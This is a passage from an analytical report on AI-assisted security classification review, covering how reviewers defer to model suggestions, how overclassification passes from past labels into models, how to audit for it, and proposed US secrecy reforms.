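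In the first experiment, 14 human classifiers judged 24 excerpts about a weapon system, each about a paragraph long. Sixteen of the excerpts were classified. Half of the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. The suggestions imitated two tools. A machine-learning tool, trained on classified and unclassified documents, gave a score, listed the terms behind it and highlighted them in the text. A rule-based tool worked from the classification guide and showed which rules applied. The researchers invented the wrong suggestions, so the experiment measured how people react to mistakes but not how often the tools make them.

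Correct suggestions made people better at telling classified from unclassified excerpts than they were alone, and wrong suggestions made them worse. When the machine-learning tool wrongly called a classified excerpt "unclassified", accuracy fell by 25 per cent compared with working alone. The researchers withheld the underlying accuracy figures for security reasons. The same mistake by the rule-based tool had no significant effect. That tool showed no rules or highlighting when it found nothing classified, and the researchers concluded that people follow a wrong suggestion more readily when it comes with more explanation.

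That result concerns wrong suggestions to release. Wrong suggestions to withhold seemed to do less harm. People who correctly rejected them took longer than they did without a suggestion, probably because they reread the excerpt to make sure. Stites and colleagues reported no difference in accuracy on unclassified excerpts. But each person saw only two wrong suggestions to withhold, for 28 judgments in total, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

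The second experiment was more realistic but even smaller. Seven classifiers read whole documents of up to 113 pages, with the rule-based tool and an interactive copy of the guide. On classified documents, correct suggestions doubled their accuracy and cut their time by 42 per cent. Wrong suggestions made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. People who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than people who correctly rejected one. The tool made no mistakes on unclassified documents, so the experiment could not show whether people would accept a suggestion to classify something harmless.

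The participants had never used the tools before and, unlike at work, could not consult colleagues. Experience might teach them when to distrust a suggestion, but it could also make them complacent. Stites and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to miss rare events, so a more accurate model may make its remaining mistakes harder to spot. At the State Department, this should matter more for wrong releases, which were much rarer in its quality checks than wrong exemptions.

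### The Glasgow study

In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis gave real British government documents to eight people with a background in politics or international relations. The participants looked for two kinds of information exempt from disclosure under Britain's freedom of information law: personal details and material that could harm international relations. They were not professional reviewers, but they had training and a manual that government experts had helped to write.

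Each person reviewed 20 documents without suggestions, 20 with suggestions from a mediocre classifier and 20 with suggestions from a perfect one. The researchers simulated both classifiers. Five documents in each batch were sensitive. The mediocre classifier missed two of those and wrongly flagged three of the 15 harmless documents, about as well as real classifiers did at the time. The published rates for each reviewer give these totals:

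| Suggestions | Harmless documents withheld, out of 120 | Sensitive documents missed, out of 40 | Words reviewed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 27 | 151 |
| Mediocre classifier | 24 | 17 | 260 |
| Perfect classifier | 27 | 6 | 244 |

Even the mediocre classifier reduced both kinds of mistake and made people much faster. So a model could reduce overclassification by untrained or overworked reviewers.

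But with the mediocre classifier, the reviewers made about as many mistakes as it did. Across the eight reviewers, the classifier wrongly flagged 24 documents and missed 16, while the reviewers wrongly withheld 24 and missed 17. The study doesn't report whether these were the same documents, so the reviewers may have mostly accepted the classifier's suggestions, or they may have corrected some of its mistakes and made new ones of their own.

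Even with the perfect classifier, people withheld 27 documents that it had correctly labelled as not sensitive. They rejected 23 per cent of its correct suggestions to release and 15 per cent of its correct suggestions to withhold. Human review can therefore also add overclassification that the model would have avoided.

When reviewers judged a document harmless against the classifier's advice, they averaged 188 words a minute, compared with 224 when they had no advice and 288 when the classifier agreed with them. The slowdown is similar to the one at Sandia, though it was not statistically significant. Reviewers were slower still, at 165 words a minute, when they agreed with the classifier that a document was sensitive, partly because they had to highlight the sensitive text. Accepting a suggestion to withhold therefore took longer than rejecting one, but it would be the easier choice in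 a redaction tool that had already blacked out the text and needed only a click.

### Reviewers working with language models

Newer studies have used language models, though not on classified records. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people online to label the themes in recorded conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 passages about health and vaccination in New York, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When people worked without suggestions, these labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to 81–87 per cent. They felt more confident but worked no faster.

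The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show. People who saw them found 19 passages in which a speaker had based a decision on data, compared with only four found without them. Many of these labels are matters of opinion, so the extra ones may not be wrong. Professionals might also be harder to sway than people hired online. But they too would have to make subjective judgments, such as whether a 25-year-old remark could still harm relations with a foreign government.

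In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect when 85 people redacted personal information. Some passages came with redactions of varying quality. Passages that started with better redactions tended to end with better ones, but the correlation was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. People disagreed most about details whose sensitivity depended on context, with some redacting nearly all of them and others hardly any.

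The most encouraging result comes from a task with clearer rules. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check whether debt collectors had met the legal requirements for winning cases that debtors had not contested. Half of the reviews came with recommendations from a language model, which quoted the passages in the court file that supported each one. Students with the assistant were 5.6 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. The accuracy figure does not separate requirements that students wrongly approved from those they wrongly rejected.

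The quotations may explain why this assistant helped when the extra information at Sandia did harm. A reader can check a suggestion against a quotation, whereas a list of suspicious words only makes the suggestion look well founded. Even with a quotation, the reader can check only whether the text meets the rule, not whether the rule protects too much.

### When the reviewer has the same bias

Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,800 harmless meeting summaries that officials and the model both withheld in the earlier example. If this reviewer wrongly withholds a fifth of harmless documents at random, 360 summaries stay secret and the other 1,440 are released. If the reviewer shares the officials' habit of withholding meeting summaries, all 1,800 stay secret, and the agency would record 1,800 checks of the model's decisions with no mistakes found.

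The Glasgow study has a version of this problem. Only one government expert had reviewed each document, and the study's "perfect" classifier always matched that expert. In earlier work by the same researchers, such experts agreed with one another only moderately. If an expert had withheld something harmless, a participant who rightly released it would have counted as wrong.

To catch a model's mistakes, reviewers also need a standard other than their office's past practice. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, sent freedom of information requests to 44 British public bodies. Only one was using AI to redact documents. Half said they had no formal redaction policy, and staff training was often poor. If a body without a policy trained a model on its past redactions, its staff would have little except those redactions to judge the model by.

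Fear of blame could make reviewers more likely to defer to the model. An official who releases a document that the software marked for withholding leaves a record of having ignored a warning. The experiments could not measure this effect, because the participants' careers did not depend on their answers. Reviewers do not always defer, though. In one of the State Department's quality checks, reviewers rejected about 170 of the model's 405 exemptions.

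### How the bias could feed on itself

A reviewer's decision can also become a label for the next model. That creates a feedback loop:

1. The model suggests withholding a document, and the reviewer accepts, perhaps after careful thought or perhaps to save time.
2. The agency records a human decision to withhold. The record doesn't show how much thought went into it.
3. Developers train the next model on these records, which resemble the old model's output more closely than the reviewers' unaided judgments would.
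4. The new model agrees with the records more often, so the agency trusts it more and may ask people to check less.

A little algebra shows what this does to the labels. Suppose the model suggests withholding every document of a certain kind. Let *d* be the share of suggestions that reviewers accept automatically, and *w* the share of these documents that they would withhold if they decided for themselves. Then

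share labelled "withhold" = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *w*

| Reviewers would withhold on their own | Labels if they never defer | Labels if they defer 25% of the time | Labels if they defer 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 30% | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose reviewers used to withhold 60 per cent of harmless meeting summaries, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 learned to withhold them all. The agency then narrows its guide, and reviewers who judged each summary for themselves would now withhold only 30 per cent. If they never deferred to the model, the next version would learn to release the summaries. If they defer half the time, 65 per cent of the new labels are still "withhold", and the next version withholds every summary. If they defer more than half the time, the next version withholds every summary even if the reviewers would release all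 the ones they judge for themselves.

The loop strengthens whatever the model already does, so it can also favour openness. If reviewers would withhold 40 per cent of a certain kind of document, the model learns to release them all. If reviewers then defer to the model half the time, only 20 per cent of the new labels will be "withhold". At the State Department, where the model can release cables on its own but people must approve every exemption, the loop might well strengthen the tendency to release. The calculation assumes that developers use only the newest labels. Mixing in older ones would slow the process.

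Schroeder and colleagues provide good evidence for the early steps. They also showed how the loop can go unnoticed. GPT-4's output had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels from people who had worked alone, but the same output scored 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An agency that saw such a rise might think its model had improved.

The later steps are an inference from how training works. None of these experiments trained a new model on the assisted labels, and no agency appears to have published a test for the loop. Some of the conditions for it exist at the State Department, which retrains its model on reviewers' decisions. The department's slides also include the line "Model predictions loaded to ADR". ADR appears to be its declassification review system, so reviewers may see the model's answer before they give their own.

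### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record a decision before they see the model's suggestion, at least for a random share of documents, and to train new models only on those decisions. The agency could also estimate *d* by comparing these decisions with the ones reviewers made after seeing a suggestion. If 65 per cent of assisted labels were "withhold" and reviewers deferred half the time, the formula would give their own rate as 30 per cent.

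Changing the display is cheaper but less certain to work. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or alternative answers. In the Glasgow study, people tended to agree with the classifier more when it displayed high confidence, even though the researchers had assigned the confidence scores largely at random. An unreliable score could therefore make reviewers defer to the model more. Requiring reviewers to mark the exact words that need protection, as the Glasgow participants had to, at least prevents them from withholding a document with one click.

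Developers can also avoid using old decisions. Worledge and colleagues had audited 100 cases that a court had already approved and found that 37 contained errors that should have been corrected first, so they didn't use the court's decisions to test their assistant. Instead, three law students labelled each of 200 cases from scratch, following written guidelines, and the majority label was used. At an average of 14 minutes per student for each case, the labelling took about 140 hours. An agency could do this for a test set, but not for the hundreds of thousands of cables it has to review each year.

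These measures keep the model's influence out of the labels, but not the reviewers' own bias.

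## How could inherited overclassification be found and corrected?

An audit can reveal inherited overclassification only if it compares the model with a better standard than its training labels, since any mistake the model copied from those labels would be scored as correct. The State Department's quality checks had this limit because its own reviewers judged the model by the department's own guidance.

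Poor labels can also make an audit find a bias that isn't there. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (Mishra and Gorana, 2021) tested speech recognition software using labels from the kind of annotators that AI firms in India usually hire. The software seemed to perform differently for urban and rural speakers, but the gap disappeared after a rigorous and expensive cleaning of the labels.

A small set of trusted answers can reveal habits that a classifier has copied from its labeller. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a model that finds notices of complaint in police misconduct files. Language models had labelled most of its training pages. Combining two types of classifier improved results in tests that relied largely on those labels, but not on 462 pages that people had checked. Andrews concluded that the combined model had picked up the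 labeller's quirks. The reviewers had seen a language model's answer before giving their own, so even these pages may not have been a fully independent test.

### Can auditors do without better answers?

Some methods search the training data for suspicious labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on pictures of faces by deliberately damaging the labels for one group. As the damage increased, the estimated error rate for that group rose from 3.1 per cent to 9.3 and then 15.0 per cent, while everyone else's stayed at about 3 per cent. But the method works only when the bias is moderate. If officials withhold every harmless meeting summary, as in the earlier 10,000-document example, the training data contains no summary labelled for release that could reveal the error.

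*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) warns that, without a measurable right answer, other methods depend on assumptions about different groups that may not hold.

Outcomes would be a better standard. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.2 million pedestrian stops by police in New York. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic people 13 to 14 percentage points more often than white people. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points, while adjusting only for the estimated risk that a person carried a weapon increased it to about 15. The first adjustment hid most of the disparity because it counted details such as "furtive movements" as reasons for a frisk, although they were poor predictors of a weapon.

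An auditor of secrecy could make the same mistake. Suppose diplomats overclassified cables about Chile but not those about Peru. If the auditor compared the two groups after adjusting for their original markings, the excess secrecy about Chile would seem justified. Jung and colleagues could estimate risk because a frisk shows whether someone has a weapon. But when a cable stays secret, no one can observe whether releasing it would have caused harm, so an auditor has to rely on expert judgment or indirect evidence.

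### Where could better answers come from?

The most widely applicable standard is a blind review by a panel from several agencies. Its members would not see the earlier decision, the model's score or one another's answers. They would probably still withhold too much, because they work under similar guides and have similar reasons to fear a leak. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurement, warned that treating one observer as error-free biases the error rates estimated for the others.

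The panel's voting rule also affects how many harmless records it releases. Suppose each of three members would independently release 80 per cent of harmless records. If release requires all three to agree, the panel will release 51 per cent of them, but a majority vote will release 90 per cent.

ISCAP's rulings have more authority because they bind every agency. But they cover only documents that requesters chose to appeal, so they are more useful as test cases than as a measure of the overall error rate. If a model still withholds a passage that ISCAP has released, its output conflicts with a binding decision. Developers would have to keep these passages out of the training data, or the model might have memorized the rulings.

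Passages that an agency once blacked out and later released are another source. Some will have become harmless with time, so a release two years after the redaction is better evidence of a mistake than one 20 years later. The most dangerous passages remain secret, so this collection can't show whether a model releases too much.

Auditors could also search withheld text for facts that the government has already published, such as Augusto Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours. This takes little effort, and a match is strong evidence of needless secrecy. But the search would miss harmless facts that nobody has published, which a model might withhold even if it releases famous ones. A public fact can also be sensitive in context, for example if a cable shows which informant reported it. Leaked facts don't count as officially public, because under the 2009 order a leak does not automatically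 declassify information.

Damage assessments after leaks are the closest thing to an observed outcome of disclosure. However, leakers choose what to expose, and the agencies that lost the secrets usually assess the damage and have a reason to emphasise it. The assessments may also miss harm that takes years to appear. For a large leak, an assessment may describe the combined effect of thousands of documents without labelling each one.

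An audit should combine these sources because a cautious panel will tend to underestimate overclassification and ISCAP's record will tend to overestimate it.

### An audit of 700 cables

Suppose an agency's reviewers withheld 20,000 of a million old cables and released the rest. That is 2 per cent, the same share the State Department withheld for 1998. Auditors draw 400 of the withheld cables at random and mix them with 300 released ones, so that the panel reviewing them can't assume every cable was once considered secret. The auditors also remove the old markings and decisions. If three panel members each spend ten minutes on every cable, the work takes 350 hours.

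The panel decides that 120 of the 400 withheld cables could be released. That gives an estimated overclassification rate of 30 per cent among withheld cables, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. Between about 5,100 and 6,900 of the 20,000 withheld cables are therefore unnecessarily secret by the panel's standard.

The margin covers only the luck of the draw, not the panel's own mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of withheld cables that are harmless, *w* the share of harmless cables that the panel would withhold, and *r* the share of sensitive cables that it would release. Then

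share the panel releases = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *r* × (1 − *p*)

If *w* is 20 per cent and *r* is 5 per cent, the true overclassification rate is 33 per cent, not 30. If the panel withholds half of all harmless cables, the true rate is 56 per cent. Auditors could estimate *w* by adding to the pile some cables that ISCAP has already released and counting how many of them the panel withholds. The estimate may be too low, because panel members may recognise some of these cables or find them easier to judge.

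Even if the panel finds nothing dangerous in the 300 released cables, other releases could still be dangerous. If 1 per cent of all releases were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent upper limit on the dangerous share is therefore about 1 per cent, or 9,800 of the agency's 980,000 releases. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

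That limit may be acceptable for diplomatic gossip but not for the names of informants. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the panel would have to check 30,000 releases without finding a mistake, which would take 15,000 hours. For the most sensitive secrets, searching every proposed release for known names and programmes would be better than relying on a sample.

Stehle and colleagues report that the State Department calculated the sample size it needed and checked about 2.5 per cent of the model's confident decisions. If reviewers rejected two of the 1,587 releases in the first check, the upper limit on the share they would reject overall is about 0.4 per cent, or some 290 of the 72,891 cables that the model had marked for release.

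To find out what the model inherited, auditors should run it on the same 700 cables, none of which it saw in training. If it withholds 108 of the 120 cables that reviewers withheld but the panel would release, it has copied 90 per cent of the reviewers' known mistakes. If it also withholds six of the 300 cables that reviewers released and the panel considers harmless, it has made six mistakes that the reviewers did not make.

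Those six scale up to about 19,600 mistakes of the model's own, compared with about 5,400 that it would copy from the reviewers. The 19,600 figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 42,000. Running the model is inexpensive, so the agency could run it on all 980,000 released cables, count exactly how many it would withhold, and ask the panel to check a sample of those.

The audit should also check whether overclassification is more common in some kinds of cable. Suppose 40 of the 400 withheld cables are meeting summaries, and the panel would release 30 of them (75 per cent) compared with 90 of the other 360 (25 per cent). Even with a margin of error of about 13 points for the summaries, chance can't plausibly explain a 50-point gap. But auditors who compare dozens of kinds of cable will find a few with high rates by chance, so they should confirm the result on new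 cables.

### Which corrections work?

Several technical corrections would help with scattered mistakes, but few would remove a consistent habit:

| Correction | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Yes, if the model ranks records correctly | No, if it ranks harmless records above sensitive ones |
| Weight errors by cost or reliability | Yes | Only if some records of the affected kind have correct labels |
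| Relabel selected records | Yes | Yes, if the new labels follow a better standard |
| Model each reviewer's leaning | Yes | Only leanings that reviewers don't share |
| Require a rule and a specific harm | Partly | Habits without a basis in the guide, but not faults in the guide |
| Send doubtful cases to people | Yes | Rarely, because the model may be confident |

Moving the threshold is the quickest correction. When Andrews raised it from 0.42 to 0.63, without retraining the model, the share of flagged pages that were correct rose from 69 to 88 per cent, but the share of wanted pages that the model found fell from 95 to 81 per cent. An agency shouldn't assume that a score is a true probability, because in the same project, pages that scored about 0.44 were wanted only about one time in five.

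Weighting errors by their severity makes a model more or less cautious in much the same way. Developers can also reweight the training examples, as Natarajan and colleagues did to correct for random labeling mistakes. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) extends the idea to labels from someone who was biased but otherwise meant to be accurate.

Suppose officials withheld 1,800 of 3,000 harmless meeting summaries and released 1,200. If developers count each release 1.6 times, the releases have a total weight of 1,920, more than the 1,800 decisions to withhold, so the model learns to release all the summaries. If officials had withheld every summary, weighting would not help because there would be no releases to count. Developers would also need an audit to learn that the summaries were harmless.

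Relabelling provides the missing information. To save effort, developers often ask experts to label the records that the model classifies with the least confidence. That works for borderline cases but would miss the meeting summaries, which the model withholds with high confidence. Experts therefore also need to relabel some of the records that the model classifies with the most confidence.

A few new labels can also have little effect if the old ones far outnumber them. If experts relabel 100 of 1,800 summaries "release", the other 1,700 are still labeled "withhold", and the model will still predict "withhold". Developers could give each new label 18 times the usual weight or discard the old labels for that kind of record. Andrews did something similar by keeping only the most authoritative label for each page. The agency then needs other records for its next audit, since a model will do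 well on the examples that developers used to correct it.

### Measuring each reviewer's leaning

Agencies can estimate how strict their reviewers are when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed the standard method, originally for medical records, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The method starts with a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority view, and uses these guesses to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

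Suppose that 30 per cent of a set of records need protection. Reviewer A withholds 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewer B is stricter and withholds 95 per cent and 60 per cent. If A releases a record and B withholds it, the probability that it needs protection is

(0.3 × 0.1 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 7 per cent

If A withholds it and B releases it, the probability is about 33 per cent. A simple vote would treat both cases as ties.

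According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method is suitable when several annotators have labelled the same items and may have different biases. A later version, GLAD, also allows for some items being harder than others. It estimates the chance of a correct label as 1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*)), where *α* is the annotator's ability and *β* is how easy the item is.

These methods need several decisions about the same record, which agencies often don't have. If files are assigned to reviewers more or less at random, an agency can still compare how often each reviewer withholds. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* uses similar variation between decision-makers in bail cases to address missing outcomes. In an archive, this comparison would show which reviewers are strict, but not which are right.

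Shared habits among reviewers are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a reviewer would endorse a correct label 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 30 per cent of the time. If reviewers judge independently, each endorsement triples the odds that the label is right, so five endorsements turn even odds into 243 to 1. But if all five reviewers share the habit that produced the label, they would endorse it whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement would not be evidence that it is right.

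Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, proved that when a shared bias persists, methods that assume independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their own method jointly tracks the possibility that a label is right and the possibility that a shared bias makes it look right. It then accepts the label, requests another check, gets a new label or sends the case to a higher authority. When shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, the method reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65 per cent compared with one that tracked the two possibilities separately.

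That gain is modest, and the method needs estimates of how strongly each bias affects each kind of check, which an agency would struggle to provide. Yang and colleagues' more useful finding is that collecting a new label can sometimes settle a question that repeatedly checking the old one can't. Auditors should therefore ask panel members what they would decide from scratch, rather than whether they agree with the existing decision.

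### Reasons and referrals

An agency could require its model to cite, for each proposal to withhold, the guide entry it relied on, the words that entry covers and the specific harm that release would cause. A model that had learned to withhold anything containing the word "intelligence" would often have no entry to cite. Auditors could also count mistakes by entry. If the model had cited the same entry for all 30 harmless summaries in the audit, the agency would know which part of its guide to rewrite.

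Making a model reason through a rule doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Larooij and Graus told models to decide whether a sentence came before a decision, then whether it expressed an opinion, and then whether the freedom of information exemption for internal deliberation applied. The small Qwen model found 75 per cent of the deliberative sentences this way, up from 46 per cent with a simple question, but it also wrongly flagged about 810 sentences, up from about 240. The commercial Gemini model found fewer deliberative sentences than it had with the simple question and wrongly flagged more. Larooij and Graus also cautioned that a language model's explanations can be plausible but incorrect.

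They also had a second model challenge the first and a third settle disagreements. The third model chose the challenger's answer in 1,538 cases, but only 740 of those changes (48 per cent) were right. The test didn't involve national security or require models to name a harm, but it still suggests that an agency should have people check the cited reasons.

Sending uncertain cases to people is more reliable, at least for borderline records. In Andrews's collection of about 2.8 million pages, the model gave 91.4 per cent a score below 0.1 and fewer than 0.1 per cent a score above 0.9. That left about 241,000 pages for closer attention. Among the pages people had checked, the model correctly rejected every page it scored below 0.1, and about 96 per cent of its scores above 0.9 were correct.

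The kind of mistake that escapes notice depends on which decisions a model may make alone. The State Department lets its model release cables but has people check every exemption. A Pentagon design in *PIDB Public Presentation* (2024) seems to do the opposite for some material. Software would apply certain exemptions automatically, and people would always review the others, using context that software supplied. If the automatic exemptions were too broad, no reviewer would see the harmless records they covered unless the agency also checked a random sample.

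### Is a model easier to audit than a workforce?

In some ways, a model is much easier to audit than a person. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that people may lie about their reasons or not know them. Auditors can't tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but they can run it, change one detail in the input and run it again. They can also examine its training data and what its developers told it to predict.

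Auditors could take 200 harmless cables that the model withholds and replace the word "intelligence" with "information". If the model then releases 150 of them, the word is causing much of the overclassification. Auditors could also change a country's name or remove an old marking, as Zainab and colleagues did when they tested how much models relied on leftover markings. This test would work less well on a human reviewer, who would remember the first version. However, changing "Chile" to "Peru" may change how sensitive a cable really is.

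Kleinberg and colleagues warned that these advantages depend on regulation that requires developers to store the training data and other components and to let auditors experiment with them. Otherwise, biased decisions could become even harder to detect. Good records would also show every case in which a person overruled the model.

A model's mistakes spread further than one person's, but they are also easier to find. Suppose 50 reviewers split 100,000 cables at random, including 3,000 harmless meeting summaries. If one reviewer always withholds such summaries, about 60 stay secret. If a model reviews every cable and makes the same mistake, all 3,000 stay secret. In a random sample of 40 summaries, auditors would expect to find fewer than one that the strict reviewer had wrongly withheld, but the model would have wrongly withheld all 40.

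Correcting a model can also be faster than correcting people. In Deccan Herald's *Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people*, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, described his research on a biased algorithm used by health systems. His team built a prototype that would fix the bias and offered health systems free help to build a new version, which many accepted. He wrote that training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

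An agency could quickly change the model's threshold and rerun the model on every withheld cable. But the agency can't take back a secret once it is released, so it should test any less cautious setting before using it. Each retraining also produces a different model, and the last audit may not apply to it.

### Who outside the agency could see the results?

So far, the State Department has mostly checked its own work. Its chief of declassification review wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that the department regularly updates its Historical Advisory Committee, which includes a representative of the American Historical Association, on its efforts to make declassification more efficient. In June 2024 the department was also designing a dashboard to monitor the model, but its public briefing did not say who would have access.

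ISOO, which already inspects classified documents, is an obvious candidate to run an independent audit. Inspectors general could also run audits within their own agencies. The public could judge the overall results without seeing any secrets if the agency published the sample size, the share of decisions that the panel overturned, and the model's threshold and version. Results for narrow subjects might have to stay classified, because a high rate of justified secrecy could reveal which subjects involve real secrets.

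Historians and journalists would find it harder to test a particular decision. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) argues that algorithms make unequal treatment easier to expose, but that plaintiffs "cannot challenge what they cannot see". In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms in areas such as employment, housing and government benefits. People who got some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. Stewart cautions that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't prove that access helped people win.

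Stewart proposes letting affected people submit altered information and see whether the decision changes, without showing them how the system works. A historian can't alter a cable that is still secret, but could submit a declassified or invented one. Unlimited access would be risky, because a foreign intelligence service could submit hundreds of invented cables about a suspected programme and learn from the scores which details were sensitive. It would be safer to have auditors with security clearances run tests proposed by outsiders and publish only the totals. They could start with passages that ISCAP has released, since those are already public and anyone can check what the model would have kept secret.

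## Which reforms would change what the models learn?

A model that learns from past decisions will become less cautious only if officials decide differently or developers change the labels it trains on. Most proposals for reducing secrecy don't mention labels. Some would change how officials decide or the rules they follow, while others would mainly help agencies review records faster.

Even a reform that changes officials' decisions may not change the model's. If a reform led reviewers to withhold 60 per cent of harmless meeting summaries instead of 90 per cent, they would release four times as many. But a model that withholds any document with an estimated probability of being withheld above 0.5 would still withhold them all.

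Old labels also delay the effect of a reform. Suppose reviewers switch from withholding every summary to releasing every one, and developers train each year's model on the latest four years of decisions, with equal numbers from each year. One year after the switch, 75 per cent of the labels for summaries are still "withhold". After two years the share is 50 per cent, and the model doesn't clearly favour release until after the third year.

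Changes to how officials mark new documents would be slow to reach a model like the State Department's, which learns from reviews of 25-year-old cables. If an officer marks a cable more sensibly in 2027, reviewers may not see it until 2052. A tool that suggests markings for new documents could reflect the change much sooner.

### Plans for machines that suggest markings

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) argued for automation mainly because of the volume of records. One intelligence agency was accumulating about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months, which the Board compared to 20 million filing cabinets of text. A reviewer can review ten cabinets a year, so a petabyte would take two million reviewers a year to finish.

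The Board described a future system in which software suggests a marking for each new document by comparing it with records that agencies have already classified, declassified or left unclassified. If an official disagrees with the suggestion, security staff and officials with original classification authority decide. The software then applies their ruling to every similar passage, old or new.

Such a system could spread corrections as widely as mistakes. If senior officials ruled that the deputy minister's remarks about the port were harmless, the software could find every document that repeated them. But rejecting a suggestion would start a formal review, while accepting one would take no effort, so busy officials would probably accept many doubtful suggestions. The Board's design could therefore create the same feedback loop that arises when reviewers defer to a model.

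The 2012 report also proposed changes to how people make these decisions. It found that reviewers routinely exempted information "without actually considering whether harm will occur". The Board wanted guides to state a specific consequence of release. It also wanted a "safe harbor" for officials who manage risk carefully and decide in good faith to classify information at a lower level or not at all. The first change would improve the labels by making officials think about harm, and the second by making them less afraid to release information.

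The safe harbour would have to be very convincing. In the earlier example, the official who fears blame classified at a 1 per cent risk, while the right cut-off for society was 20 per cent. To raise the official's cut-off to 20 per cent, the safe harbour would have to reduce the expected personal harm of a leak from 99 units to 4. An official might doubt that superiors would still call a decision careful after it had led to a leak.

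The Board also recommended replacing the three classification levels with two. That would simplify the choice of level, but it wouldn't make officials leave more information unclassified. Agencies responded to the Board's recommendations with a number of negative comments, and the Board told the President that there was "little recognition among Government practitioners that there is a fundamental problem".

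Eight years later, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *A Vision for the Digital Age* (2020) put more emphasis on AI. It proposed a shared declassification system for the whole government and a single senior official, initially the Director of National Intelligence, with authority to make agencies adopt it. The Federation of American Scientists' *PIDB Urges Modernization of Classification System* (2020) pointed out that the diagnosis and the call for technology were not new, since the Board had made similar recommendations in 2007. The Board was still pressing for a lead official in its answers to senators' questions after a September 2020 hearing.

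In its 2020 report, the Board claimed that pilot tests and tools already in use "conclusively demonstrate superior accuracy to human review". The footnote cites only the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's project to merge its classification guides, which did not test accuracy. The Board also described a pilot on 87,000 emails from the Reagan administration as substantially accurate at identifying classified information. But to show that software is more accurate than reviewers, the Board needed a standard other than the reviewers' own decisions.

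The Board also wanted agencies to review the most historically valuable records systematically and leave the rest until a researcher asked for them. This would change which records get labels. Historians would get important records sooner, but developers would have fewer labeled examples of routine paperwork, so a model might handle it badly.

### Connelly's engine and the Sensible Classification Act

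Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, argued for automation in his 2023 book *The Declassification Engine*. He worked on the 2016 study of State Department cables, and his group trained programs on declassified documents to judge which records should stay secret. The Bulwark's *Can AI Really Help Solve the Problem of Overclassification?* reported that he had so far met "a wall of skepticism" from agencies. Its reviewer thought Connelly's history of secrecy was one-sided and would not trust the AI programs of early 2023 with life-and-death decisions about secrets. The State Department began using its own model that spring, though on old cables, nearly all of which it expected to release.

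In *Book Review*, Terence Check, a government lawyer giving his personal opinion, asked whether anyone could audit Connelly's programs and whether relying on a handful of declassified collections had slanted their results. He compared such reliance to training facial recognition only on police mugshots, which can bias it against Black people because they are overrepresented in those photos. He also argued that declassification is ultimately a policy question, which a program can't settle.

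Connelly's approach would therefore mostly make review faster if agencies adopted it under the present rules. It could also change the labels if agencies re-examined the records on which the program and officials disagreed, but they would miss any record that both had mislabeled.

The Sensible Classification Act of 2023 also concentrated on technology. *Sensible Classification Act of 2023, Sec. 7* (2023), in the AGORA database of AI legislation, would have given an official in the White House budget office a year to research a government-wide system that used AI for classification and declassification. The President would then have reported to Congress on whether to adopt it, and the report could have been classified. A nearly identical provision, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 758*, would have required that report to be classified. AGORA lists both bills as defunct.

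Many of the proposals survived in the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2024. Federal News Network's *Lawmakers find room for classification reforms in compromise NDAA* reported that the bill gave agencies a year to plan a shared technology system. The bill also required training to promote "sensible classification" and hold employees accountable for overclassifying. Congress left out a limit on delegating the authority to classify, and all of a second bill that would have raised the threshold for classifying information and "taxed" agencies that classified too much.

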